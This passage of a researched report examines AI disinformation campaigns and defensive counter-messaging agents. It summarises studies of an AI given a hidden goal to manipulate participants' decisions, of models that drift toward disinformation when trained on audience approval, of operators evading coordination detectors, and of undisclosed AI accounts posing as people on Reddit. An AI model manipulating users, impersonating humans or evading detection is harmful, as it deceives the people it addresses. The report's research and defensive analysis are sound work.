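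Estimates of how often this happens differ, largely because the studies tested models on different questions. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. About 70 percent of each model's answers repeated a contested or false claim. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) put 6,000 questions to five leading models and found that fewer than 10 percent of the answers aligned with Kremlin narratives. Its questions came from news reports about Ukraine as well as from propaganda, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions.

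The 70 percent figure also includes answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated it (roughly 20 percent of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48 percent (roughly 34 percent of all its answers). When asked eight times whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral sometimes said yes and sometimes said there was no evidence.

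Together, the two studies suggest that chatbots rarely repeat propaganda in ordinary use but often do so when asked about the obscure or brand-new claims that a campaign can invent. In the test by NPR and NewsGuard, the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, and people see those summaries without choosing to ask a chatbot.

### Publishing the facts early

Blocking known propaganda sites may not stop an AI from agreeing with their false claims. The Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, which cut the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. Yet Claude agreed with the false claims about as often as before, though 34 answers are too few to be sure. Blocking a site doesn't remove copies of its story elsewhere or supply a better source.

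Reliable coverage seems to help. The chatbots that NewsGuard tested handled the Russian massacre in Bucha, which news organisations had covered extensively, far better than the invented pilot. NewsGuard, where Sadeghi works, has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells AI companies data for debunking false claims. But the contrast between NPR's results and Full Fact's also suggests that reliable coverage helps.

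An AI agent could help the people who publish the facts, without posting anything itself. It could watch for new rumours, ask the main chatbots about them, and report any false answers to the election office. Greene and Shapiro have automated much of this testing. With colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, they also tested how well AI models answered practical questions about voting in 2026, and every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish. An office that publishes only in English may therefore fill the information gap for only some of its voters.

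Forecasts could help the office decide which rumours to investigate first. USC Information Sciences Institute's *What If We Could See Disinformation Coming?* describes a system that predicts, days in advance, when a false rumour will spread from one platform to another. A few days would be enough to investigate many local rumours and publish the findings, if the predictions are reliable enough to justify an official's time.

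Early publishing works best for subjects that people can foresee. An election office knows that someone will make false claims about rejected ballots, so it can publish the number rejected each day and the reasons for rejection in a form that software can read. But nobody can deny an accusation before a campaign invents it, and a denial the next morning would have come too late for many people who saw the Talarico video. For those first hours, the Council on Foreign Relations article gives the responsibility to AI companies, whose chatbots should tell users when information is scarce or thinly sourced.

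One accurate page from an identifiable office is usually enough. Schroeder and colleagues describe how the pro-Kremlin Pravda network copies its articles across hundreds of sites, apparently so that AI systems will absorb them. A defender who copied true articles this way would be using the same deception and making it harder to tell independent sources from copies.

### A second AI that warns the reader

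A defending AI can also advise one person privately. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this with 120 people in *LLM Wardens*. Each participant made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which investment fund to choose, which business strategy to present to a board, and how much access to give a coding assistant. In two of the four conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate. For some participants, a second LLM, the "warden", read the conversation and sent them a private message when it detected manipulation. The warden couldn't block anything, and participants could ignore its messages.

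The manipulative AI succeeded 65.4 percent of the time without the warden and 30.4 percent with it. The reduction ranged from 45 percentage points for the investment decision to 19 for hiring, where it could have been due to chance. The warden was an older and weaker model than the manipulator, which suggests that a reader wouldn't need the most advanced AI for protection.

When the first AI was honest, the warden did some harm, lowering the share of participants who made the appropriate decision by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, it too often mistook a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the participant. The harm was less clear when participants decided whether to share their files, because they usually offered narrower access instead of refusing.

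Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is. Half of the conversations in the experiment were manipulative, but most real ones presumably aren't. The table below shows what would happen in 10,000 conversations if 1 in 100 were manipulative and the warden worked as well as it did in the experiment.

| | Conversations | Effect of the warden |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 100 | Prevents about 35 bad decisions |
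| Honest | 9,900 | Spoils about 850 good decisions |

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five is manipulative. This threshold is rough because the 8.6-point estimate comes from only about 240 honest conversations. But it suggests that people should use a warden selectively, for example when an unknown account asks them for money, and that developers should work on reducing false alarms before anyone leaves one running all day.

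All four tasks were private, nonpolitical decisions. The researchers could specify in advance which answers were better, but political questions often involve competing values. A warden that mistakes a discussion of two job candidates for manipulation might do the same with an honest argument about taxes. Someone would need to test it on political conversations, including honest ones from several parties, before offering it to voters.

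### Labels and warnings in advance

Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms offer optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and briefly explain where they came from. Users could hide these posts or see fewer of them. The software would look for unusual coordination between accounts, not for false statements, so nobody would have to decide what is true. It could do the scoring on the user's device to protect privacy.

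The proposal comes without a trial, and its main difficulty is that genuine movements also coordinate. If 500 nurses share the same message the evening before a strike vote, their accounts may look much like a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that detection is difficult in such cases, and that swarms could file false reports to get their opponents labelled. Labels for suspected bots can also miss a campaign that relies on people. They would have missed most of Storm-1516's posts about Zelenskyy if those posts came from paid influencers and the real people who believed them.

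Advance warnings could help against campaigns like that one. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that defensive agents alert communities to an emerging campaign before it takes hold, though they give no results for this either. The warning needn't describe the exact story, because campaigns reuse their methods. Storm-1516 made a similar false accusation against Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, in the 2024 election, two years before the Talarico video. An election office could have told Texans in September 2026 to expect a fake whistleblower shortly before the vote, and advised them to wait for a named news organisation to confirm any such story.

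A real whistleblower might come forward in the same week as a warning. A general warning to doubt dramatic accusations would then help a guilty politician as much as an innocent one, and constant talk of foreign manipulation can make people suspicious of everyone. Warnings should therefore describe a specific method and explain how to check a claim, instead of just telling people to be sceptical.

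### Which option suits which problem?

These options differ in whom they can reach, what happens when they go wrong, whether they crowd out human speech, and how much choice they leave to the reader.

| | Reach | Likely false alarm | Effect on human posts | Reader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public rebuttal | People who see the reply | Corrects a true post or a joke in public | Adds one post per reply | Can ignore it but didn't ask for it |
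| Dilution | People following the subject | None, since it doesn't judge posts | Buries honest posts too | Little, since the extra posts fill the feed |
| Early publishing | People who search or ask a chatbot | An official error could spread to many answers | None | Looks it up when interested |
| Private warden | People who turn it on | Makes someone distrust honest advice | None | Can ignore it or turn it off |
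| Optional swarm labels | People who turn them on | Labels a real person as a bot | May hide genuine posts | Decides whether to use them |
| Warning in advance | People who see it before the campaign | Casts doubt on a true story | Little, if brief | Can ignore it but didn't ask for it |

Publishing early is the best first step for most defenders. It doesn't require them to guess who is behind an account, it adds no posts to people's feeds, and it gives chatbots, fact-checkers and Community Notes writers a source to cite. Even a defender who plans to run a reply bot needs to publish first so the bot has something to link to. Dilution is the worst option because it harms honest speakers and has the least evidence of helping.

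Wardens and labels leave readers the most choice, which also limits their reach. People who already worry about manipulation are the most likely to turn them on, while someone who believes the false post about the ballots may never search for the county's figures or install a warning tool. A public reply can still reach that person if it appears high enough in the thread.

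## What happens when two automated campaigns answer each other?

Two automated campaigns that answer each other can escalate by posting more, by moving from facts to outrage and deception, and by getting better at hiding what they are. The risk is greatest with unsolicited reply bots and covert fleets, because nothing outside those systems limits what they post.

Two covert campaigns fought each other in the Central African Republic in 2020, before language models could run such campaigns. French and Russian operators used fake Facebook accounts to pose as local people. According to Daily Sabah, the French accounts began with pro-French messages and turned to attacking "Russian fake news" after Facebook suspended a Russian-linked campaign in October 2019. The French accounts and new Russian accounts then tried to expose each other. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *More-troll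 Kombat* describes how the rivals posted in the same groups, commented on each other's posts, befriended each other and, according to one source, set traps for each other in private messages.

Neither side built a significant audience. The French operators could have called their work a defence against disinformation, but they used fake personas and sometimes doctored photos, much as their opponents did.

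### The Wikipedia bots

*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) examines how bots undid each other's edits on 13 language editions of Wikipedia between 2001 and 2010. It counts reverts, in which one editor cancels another's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. Over the ten years, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average for humans was 3. Bots typically took about a month to respond to each other, and some exchanges lasted for years. But the bots also made far more edits than people did, and a smaller share of those edits were reverts.

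Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the analysis and also looked at why the bots had made these edits. They found that the great majority of the supposed fights were routine maintenance. In March 2013, for example, a program called Addbot removed links that other bots had added, 146,614 times in 20 days. Wikipedia had moved the links to a central database, and its Bot Approvals Group had agreed that Addbot should delete the old copies. By the earlier study's measure, these deletions would be the largest bot fight on record.

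Some real conflicts remained. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) describes pairs of bots that reverted each other for years without anyone noticing, and attributes this mainly to conflicting instructions. Two honest correcting agents could do the same. For example, if one had Monday's count of rejected ballots and the other had Tuesday's, they could keep "correcting" each other under the false gardener's post.

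Wikipedia was also an easy case. Its bots had labelled accounts and official approval, and their owners all wanted a better encyclopedia. An influence campaign won't register with an approvals group or stop when an administrator asks it to.

### Why cheaper messages lead to more posts

A standard model of contests, which economists also apply to lobbying and advertising, shows why volume might escalate. The numbers here are invented.

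Suppose an attacker posts x messages and a defender posts y. The attention that readers give to the two campaigns is worth V to each side, and the attacker's share of it is x/(x + y). If each message costs c, the attacker's net gain is:

V × x/(x + y) − c × x

One more message raises the attacker's share by about y/(x + y)². The attacker therefore keeps adding messages until V × y/(x + y)² falls to c. The defender makes the same calculation, so both end up posting the same number. Setting y equal to x gives V/(4x) = c, so each side posts V/(4c) messages.

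The table shows what happens when V is 1,000 and ordinary people write 5,000 posts on the same subject.

| Cost of a message | Posts by each side | Spending by each side | Each side's share of the contested attention | Human share of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,500 | 250 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 25,000 | 250 | 50% | 9% |

When messages cost a tenth as much, each side posts ten times as many. Neither side gains attention or saves money, and ordinary people's posts become much harder to find.

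Neither side can safely stop posting while the other continues. If the defender posts nothing, the attacker gets all of the contested attention, even if it posts only once.

That last result is too simple, because a campaign with no organised opponent still competes with ordinary people. If the 5,000 human posts count in the same contest and a message costs 0.01, an unopposed attacker does best by posting about 17,400 messages, which gives it 78 percent of all posts and leaves people with 22 percent. If a defender joins in to protect the public, each campaign posts about 24,800 messages. The attacker's share falls to 45 percent, but the human share also falls, to 9 percent.

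The model treats all messages alike, so it doesn't distinguish a good rebuttal from dilution. It also leaves out whether posts are true, how platforms rank them, and whether readers tire of the subject and leave. An attacker who mainly wants to make a discussion unusable might welcome the extra posts.

The model also covers only a single contest, whereas *Polarization by Design* (2025) models two rival elites who compete repeatedly as AI makes persuasion cheaper. A closely divided, highly polarised public is easy for one side to win over but also easy for its rival to win back. Cheaper persuasion can therefore increase or reduce polarisation, depending on which consideration matters more to the elites.

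### From facts to outrage, and from open to hidden

Competition can also change the content of the messages, even if nobody intends it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open-weight models write competing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by another language model, chose the version it preferred in each pair. El and Zou then trained the two models on the winning versions.

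The trained models won more often, but harmful content in their messages also increased in nine of the ten comparisons. In election messages by the model Qwen, the share containing disinformation rose from 5.7 percent to about 7.2 percent, and the share with populist rhetoric rose from 26.7 to about 29.9 percent. In its social media posts, disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent under one training method. These increases occurred even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, in which disinformation fell.

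These increases are modest in absolute terms, and the researchers tested only the trained sales messages on real people. Even so, the experiment shows how a well-meaning operator could go wrong. An agent that learns from likes and shares may slowly adopt its opponent's style, and its operator might notice only that engagement is rising.

A different kind of escalation occurs between operators who hide their campaigns and defenders who try to detect them. Detection software usually looks for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to respond by training their agents to imitate the patterns of a genuine movement. Defenders then have to find new signs, which attackers learn to avoid. Since no detector will catch everything, defenders can realistically aim only to make attacks more expensive and riskier.

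Public replies could speed this up. If an agent announces that it identified an account by its posting times, it has told the operator what to change. A reply that addresses only the claim reveals less. A defender that labels all its accounts doesn't have to hide them, so it can stay out of this part of the race, which the French operators could not do.

### Two simulated contests

Researchers have simulated contests between AI campaigns, with conflicting results. In *Competing LLM Agents in a Non-Cooperative Game of Opinion Polarisation*, Qasmi, Naseem and Nasim (2025) gave one language model the job of spreading misinformation and another the job of debunking it. The audience was a network of 50 simulated people, each with an opinion from −1 to 1. At the start, 20 sided with the debunker, 10 sided with the misinformation and 20 were neutral. A third model scored the strength of each message,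 and stronger messages used up more of the debunker's limited budget.

The results depended on how different two nodes' opinions could be before the nodes stopped influencing each other. In the main runs, which lasted 100 rounds, the debunker's strength got no early boost.

| Largest difference at which nodes still influence each other | Sided with the debunker at the end | Sided with the misinformation at the end | Polarisation |
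|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 25% | About 40% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 35% | About 70% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 38% | About 80% |

Both sides gained supporters at the higher settings, mostly from the neutral nodes, and the population became more divided. In separate 50-round runs at the 0.9 setting, the debunker used more of its resources early, sending messages 1.2 times as strong for the first 20 rounds. Its support peaked at 52 percent. Polarisation rose sharply during those 20 rounds and then gradually declined. Qasmi and colleagues see a trade-off between quick gains and running out of resources, but in a population of 50, the difference between 50 and 52 percent is one node.

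The paper's printed rule for updating opinions also has a problem, because it moves two nodes with fairly similar opinions apart, while the standard version of this model moves them closer together. If one node is at 0.2, its neighbour is at 0.4, and the setting for how far nodes move is 0.3, the standard rule moves the first node up to 0.26, but the printed rule moves it down to 0.14.

The printed rule may be a misprint. *Simulating Influence Dynamics with LLM Agents* (Nasim, Gilani and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related simulator from the same group in which opinions do move closer. But if the software used the rule as printed, the rule itself produced much of the rise in polarisation. The scores for message strength are another weakness, since two judging models often gave the same message different scores.

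### A population that uses words

In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) replaced the numerical opinions with written ones. Their population had 30 agents, all using the same language model but with different ages, jobs and locations. In each round, every agent read the opinions of four others and rewrote its own. One campaign agent had instructions to argue that a claim was true, and another to argue that it was false. Each could deliver 250 messages over 25 rounds. Eight rounds without campaign messages followed, to show whether any effect lasted. Afterwards, a separate model scored every opinion from −1 (full rejection) to +1 (full acceptance).

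The researchers ran 992 simulations using eight claims, some false, some contested and some well supported. They compared the population in each contest with an identical one that received no campaign messages.

Opinions moved even without a campaign. Average acceptance of the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism fell by 0.15. Acceptance of the claim that vaccination has greatly reduced child deaths rose by 0.15, although both populations had started with the same mix of opinions. On the MMR claim, this drift made up about two-fifths of the total change when both campaigns were active. Without the no-campaign comparison, a researcher might have credited the whole change to the debunker.

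After Nasim and Fay subtracted the drift, opinions still tended to move towards the better-supported side, whichever agent was campaigning. The agent assigned to argue against the vaccination claim raised acceptance of it by 0.21 when it campaigned alone. The agent assigned to argue that nuclear power is not the safest large-scale source of electricity raised acceptance of that well-supported claim by 0.08.

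The truth appeared to win partly because the agents did not always argue their assigned sides, and in some contests both campaigns argued for the same side. In the MMR contest, 97 percent of the messages from the agent assigned to defend the claim said that it was false. The agent assigned to claim that 5G networks harm health did so in only 7 percent of its messages and hedged in 55 percent. On vaccination, the agent assigned to oppose the claim argued for it 58 percent of the time.

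On the three contested claims, both agents mostly followed their instructions, pulling opinion in opposite directions and partly or wholly cancelling each other out. They also mostly followed instructions on the mostly false claim that approved genetically modified foods pose special health risks, which makes that claim a fairer test of whether truth has an advantage. When each agent campaigned alone on it, the promoting agent's early gains had disappeared by the end of the quiet rounds, while the opposing agent's effect lasted. This result favours the defender, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single claim.

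Nasim and Fay also tested whether each side should spend its budget early, late or evenly throughout, using the contested claim that economic growth can be fully separated from carbon emissions. The side arguing for the claim gained 0.15 when it spent early and its opponent spent late, but only 0.06 when both spent early and 0.03 when both spent late. It did best by posting at a different time from its opponent, which generally did best when the two overlapped.

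These aims are incompatible, so whichever pair of fixed schedules the two sides chose, one side could do better by switching. In game theory terms, the contest had no equilibrium in pure strategies, which are plans that involve no randomising. This result held in 81 percent of the checks in which the researchers resampled their data. It disappeared when they sent messages on the same schedules to a population with numerical opinions, where both sides did best by always spending late.

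If people responded in the same way, a defender would do better to keep some of its budget in reserve, so it could answer while a campaign was active, than to post on a fixed schedule. The simulation didn't test this directly, because both sides had to choose their schedules in advance.

### Why these populations tell us little about people

Polarisation rose in the simulation by Qasmi and colleagues, whereas in Nasim and Fay's, opinions on every claim became more alike even without a campaign, and campaigns strengthened the effect. The difference probably comes from how the simulated people change their minds, and a defender would need to know how real people do this.

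The agents in the second simulation also shared one language model, so their drift towards well-supported claims may reflect that model's training more than anything they read during the contest. When allowed to choose their own opening opinions, the agents all hedged and scored exactly 0, so the researchers had to assign them differing views. Nasim and Fay cite a comparison in which groups of role-playing models converged too much relative to real discussions.

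Unlike real people, the simulated people also read every campaign message that reached them, and they couldn't stay silent or say one thing while believing another. Nasim and Fay present their results as findings about artificial populations. The results can show researchers what to check, such as drift and whether each agent argues its side, but they aren't useful for predicting an election.

### When people hear both sides

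Most persuasion experiments on people, including those by Hackenburg and colleagues, test one persuader at a time. A few have had two AIs debate in front of a human judge, mainly to find out whether debate could help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, before and after a text discussion with AI. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical of those views. In some sessions, one copy of GPT-4o argued for one answer, which was false about half the time. In others, two copies argued for opposite answers. Participants could question the AIs, which had reference sources to cite.

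Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with two AIs but slipped from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with one. The single-AI figures combine honest and misleading advice, and regrouping the paper's results by whether the AI argued for the true answer shows a large difference between the two.

| Who argued | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI, for the true answer | 62% | 84% |
| One AI, for the false answer | 61% | 37% |
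| Two AIs, one for each answer | 63% | 70% |

The results in the table are the most direct evidence that arguing back can help. A misleading AI with no opponent left people much worse off, but when an honest AI answered it, people ended up slightly better informed than they were at the start. People did best when they heard only the honest AI, so removing a false campaign would be better than answering it, where removal is possible and legitimate.

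The debates raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups of participants. Among the sceptics, however, accuracy also rose by 5 points with a single adviser, so the advantage of two advisers was too small to distinguish from chance.

In real threads, the two sides rarely get both equal time and a reader who questions them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) put participants in a position closer to a bystander's. Participants read a finished debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The debates covered scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft.

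Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among those who talked to a single AI that argued for one answer. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the debate readers started unusually low. Some of their improvement may have been a return to chance, though they finished above it. When groups discussed a debate after reading it, their accuracy didn't improve any further.

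The same debates gave mixed results when weaker AI models judged them. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, but accuracy fell sharply for Gemma, a small open-weight model. Deployers therefore shouldn't assume that a model that scores their agent's arguments will react to them as people would.

A defending agent can also do harm by giving in. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes a Japanese experiment with 480 participants in which a second agent gave counter-arguments to an AI persuader in front of the user. Participants who saw the second agent give in tended to be persuaded too. An agent that concedes a false point in public could therefore be worse than no agent. It should still admit real mistakes, so it needs a way to check new evidence before it agrees.

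### Do honest defenders fight at a disadvantage?

Schroeder and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that benevolent swarms could simply counter malicious ones. Platforms often reward posts that provoke outrage, fear or group loyalty, which are the manipulator's main tools. Honest defenders also can't use deception, impersonation or emotional exploitation, which help make malicious swarms effective.

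The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues showed that a defender loses little by giving up lies once someone is reading. In the first experiment, the debunker also had an advantage that the averages didn't show. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16 percent of the people who heard the case against a conspiracy theory, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for one. Costello and colleagues suggest that debunking bots might have an advantage in a direct contest, because people became much less willing to share the theories, but they didn't run an experiment in which both bots argued at once.

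The models' own knowledge may help too. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. If those beliefs are usually accurate, the honest side gains. But the judges in that study were language models, and an attacker can choose or retrain a model that argues well for anything.

The claimed disadvantage is more convincing when it comes to reaching people. El and Zou's models became more populist as they learned to please an audience, which fits the claim that populist language attracts attention. Posts supporting Storm-1516's accusations also far outnumbered those debunking them.

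A ban on impersonation also prevents the defender from appearing to be many people. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people often adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, so a thousand fake citizens can create a consensus that one labelled agent can't match. None of the experiments with two AIs tested this, since each side always had a single speaker.

Checking facts also costs money. In the contest model, each side's share of the contested attention is the other side's cost per message divided by the sum of the two costs. If a defender pays 0.10 per message because a person reviews each one, and the attacker pays 0.01, the defender gets 0.01/0.11, or about 9 percent of the attention. Total posting by the campaigns falls from 50,000 to about 9,100, because the attacker needs fewer posts to stay ahead. A careful defender therefore posts less than the attacker but does much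 less damage to everyone else's conversation.

Honest defenders can therefore hold their own when people read the arguments, but they're likely to lose when the outcome depends on how often people see each side. They should look for places where one good answer is as prominent as the claim, such as a note attached to the post, rather than try to match a swarm's output.

### Rate limits, triggers and stopping rules

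Rate limits work best when they apply to both sides. If a platform limited each campaign in the first version of the contest model to 2,500 posts, the human share would return to 50 percent even at 0.01 per message, and neither side would gain an advantage. X's quota for AI note writers is one such limit. A limit on each account would do little against a swarm with 1,000 accounts, so the platform would have to work out which accounts share an operator.

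A defender can also limit itself. If it stopped at 2,500 posts and the attacker had no limit, the attacker's best choice in the model would fall from 25,000 posts to about 13,300. The defender would get only 16 percent of the contested attention, but the share of posts written by people would rise from 9 percent to 24 percent.

How low a rate limit is set matters more than whether one exists. Wikipedia's policy usually required bots to wait 10 seconds between edits, which still allowed 8,640 edits a day. Addbot averaged about 7,300, which is below that limit. People had approved its specific task and any administrator could have blocked it, which kept its work from being a disaster. A sensible limit for a reply bot would depend on how many people are in the discussion rather than how fast the software can post.

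Schroeder and colleagues would also let defensive agents act only where someone has detected and verified manipulation. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) gives some support for this. Its simulation placed up to six manipulators with extreme views in networks of AI agents, then added moderators. Some moderators always stayed neutral, while others took the opposite side from most of their neighbours.

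The contrary moderators generally worked better when opinions were highly polarised and manipulators were present. When there were no manipulators, these moderators could increase polarisation by bringing extreme views into moderate groups. Neither kind of moderator could return a manipulated network to its original state. Making all the simulated users more active also helped, because the manipulators no longer dominated the conversation. The users were again simulated, but moderators that argue when there are no manipulators could plausibly polarise real people too.

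Verification takes time, however, and the extra attention to Storm-1516's stories mostly faded within a week or two of their release. A campaign could be over before investigators show who is behind it. A deployer could therefore allow one labelled correction once a well-sourced finding shows that a popular claim is false, whoever posted the claim. It could require evidence of a coordinated campaign for anything more, such as replies across many threads.

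Stopping rules matter because software can keep replying indefinitely. The few Wikipedia bots that were really in conflict could continue for years because none was instructed to stop and ask a person. Long exchanges may also change the agent. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), agents that talked with an AI persuader came to treat their beliefs as more important and committed more money and time to them. After about ten turns, they also became slightly more supportive of violent protest than agents in a comparison group. An agent that writes each reply without access to the earlier conversation should be less exposed to this effect, though it might repeat itself.

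The agent answering the false gardener could post the county's figure once in each large thread and update that reply if the figure changed. It would respond to another accusation from the gardener only if the accusation contained a new factual claim that many people were reading. After a second exchange, or if another correcting agent disputed its figure, it would stop and alert someone at the election office. The gardener might then post the last reply in the thread, but other readers would already have the count and a link to its source.

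## Must a counter-messaging agent say what it is and who runs it?

A counter-messaging agent should tell readers that an AI wrote the message, who runs the agent, whether other accounts belong to the same effort, and what the effort is for. As of late 2026, laws require only part of this, and nearly all experiments on disclosure have tested only whether it matters that the writer is an AI.

An account can disclose that it is an AI and still mislead people. Suppose an account called Ballot Facts replies to the false gardener. Its figure of 212 rejected ballots is correct, and its profile marks it as automated.

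| What to disclose | What readers see | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the writer is an AI | "Automated account" | An AI writes every reply |
| Who runs and pays for it | The name Ballot Facts | The re-election campaign of the county's top election official |
| Whether accounts are coordinated | Forty automated accounts with different names | One operator runs all forty |
| What it is trying to achieve | "Helping voters get the facts" | Ending calls for an audit before the vote |

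A reader could reasonably take Ballot Facts for a neutral service and the forty accounts for forty separate services that had reached the same conclusion.

Full disclosure can be short. The county's own agent could begin with this 105-character statement: "Automated reply from the county election office. Our only account. We correct false claims about ballots."

Purpose is the hardest of these facts to verify, because almost any operator can claim to be helping voters. Operators can make the claim easier to check by publishing the rule that triggers a reply and a log of every reply. If the log contains only corrections of claims that hurt one candidate, readers have reason to suspect that the agent's purpose is to help that candidate.

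### Does a label weaken the message?

Telling people that an AI wrote a message does not seem to make it much less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told a third group nothing about the author.

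Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. About 95 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but the label made little difference to how much their support changed.

| AI label compared with | Difference in persuasion, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No label | +0.1 | −1.7 to +2.0 |
| Human expert label | −1.0 | −2.9 to +0.8 |
| Human expert label, among older readers | −3.1 | −5.8 to −0.5 |

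Only the difference among older readers was statistically significant, and age was one of five characteristics the researchers checked. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

For a deployer deciding whether to label an open account, the relevant comparison is with no label, and there labeling made almost no difference. The comparison with a human expert is more relevant to a covert fleet, because a fake persona claims to be a person. Pretending to be human might gain a point, though a gain of almost three is also consistent with the data.

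Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people had firm views on, so that the messages would have a chance to persuade. They also described the AI as an expert. A plain "bot" label in a heated thread about an election could reduce persuasion more than their label did.

The result also held in conversations. Boissin and colleagues had 955 participants discuss conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs with an AI model. They randomly varied whether participants thought they were talking to an AI tool or a human expert, and whether the model used a human-like tone. Neither significantly changed how much belief fell.

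Other researchers have found that people respond less favorably to messages they think an AI wrote. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI author instead of a human one, especially a human expert. In another study, people liked vaccine messages by GPT-3 less when they thought an AI had written them than when they thought human authorities such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had.

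Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers measured. The studies that found a penalty asked people what they thought of a message, whereas Gallegos and colleagues mainly measured whether people's support for a policy changed. In a third study in the survey, people rated an adviser as less competent after learning that it was an AI, but they rated its advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. The difference in measures can't be the whole explanation, because Gallegos and colleagues found no penalty in accuracy ratings either. The vaccine study also compared an AI with the CDC, so trust in that agency may explain some of the difference.

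Disclosing who runs an agent may hurt its reception more than disclosing that it's an AI. In the experiments on economic misconceptions and on Grok's fact-checks, people's reactions depended on whether they saw the AI as partisan or on which company's name was attached to it. A deployer with an unpopular name therefore has a strong incentive to omit it, though many readers would want to know it.

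If labels barely weaken a message, they also do little to protect readers from a hostile AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried teaching people instead. Some of their 274 American participants watched a video on the history of AI, and others played a game in which they acted as a language model in training. An AI then asked them for a charitable donation, tried to get money from them without giving a cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel. The odds that the AI succeeded were 42 percent lower among people who had played the game, a result that was only just statistically significant. Its success rate also fell when it asked for charitable donations, so people who understand persuasive AI better may resist honest agents too.

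The case for labels should therefore rest on letting readers decide for themselves how much the source matters and showing them whom to hold responsible when a message is wrong, not on making AI less persuasive.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

An experiment on r/changemyview showed how people may react when they discover undisclosed AI accounts in their community. Members of this Reddit forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) describes how a University of Zurich team posted AI-written replies there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. The accounts made more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

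Some of the accounts claimed experiences no machine could have had. One posed as a male rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and a third as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A separate bot scanned users' profiles to help tailor the replies, according to VICE's *AI chatbots secretly ran a mind control experiment on Reddit*.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports the researchers' defence. They said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had ethics approval, that they had read every comment before posting it, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments.

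The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. According to the moderators, the university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but declined to stop publication, describing the risks as minimal and the insights as important. Reddit suspended the accounts. 404 Media reported that Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the university then said it would investigate and review how it assesses such studies, and that the researchers had decided not to publish.

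The false identities were part of the persuasion. Writing "I am a Black man" before criticising Black Lives Matter offers personal experience as evidence, and here that experience was invented. The researchers had a better excuse than most covert campaigns will have, since they were studying a real danger, people checked each comment, and the forum's members had asked for counter-arguments. But none of this made the evidence true. A reply that gives a ballot count and links to the source can make its case without a false identity.

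The researchers also had alternatives. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. If a team expects a community to refuse, that is a reason to look for another method rather than to avoid asking.

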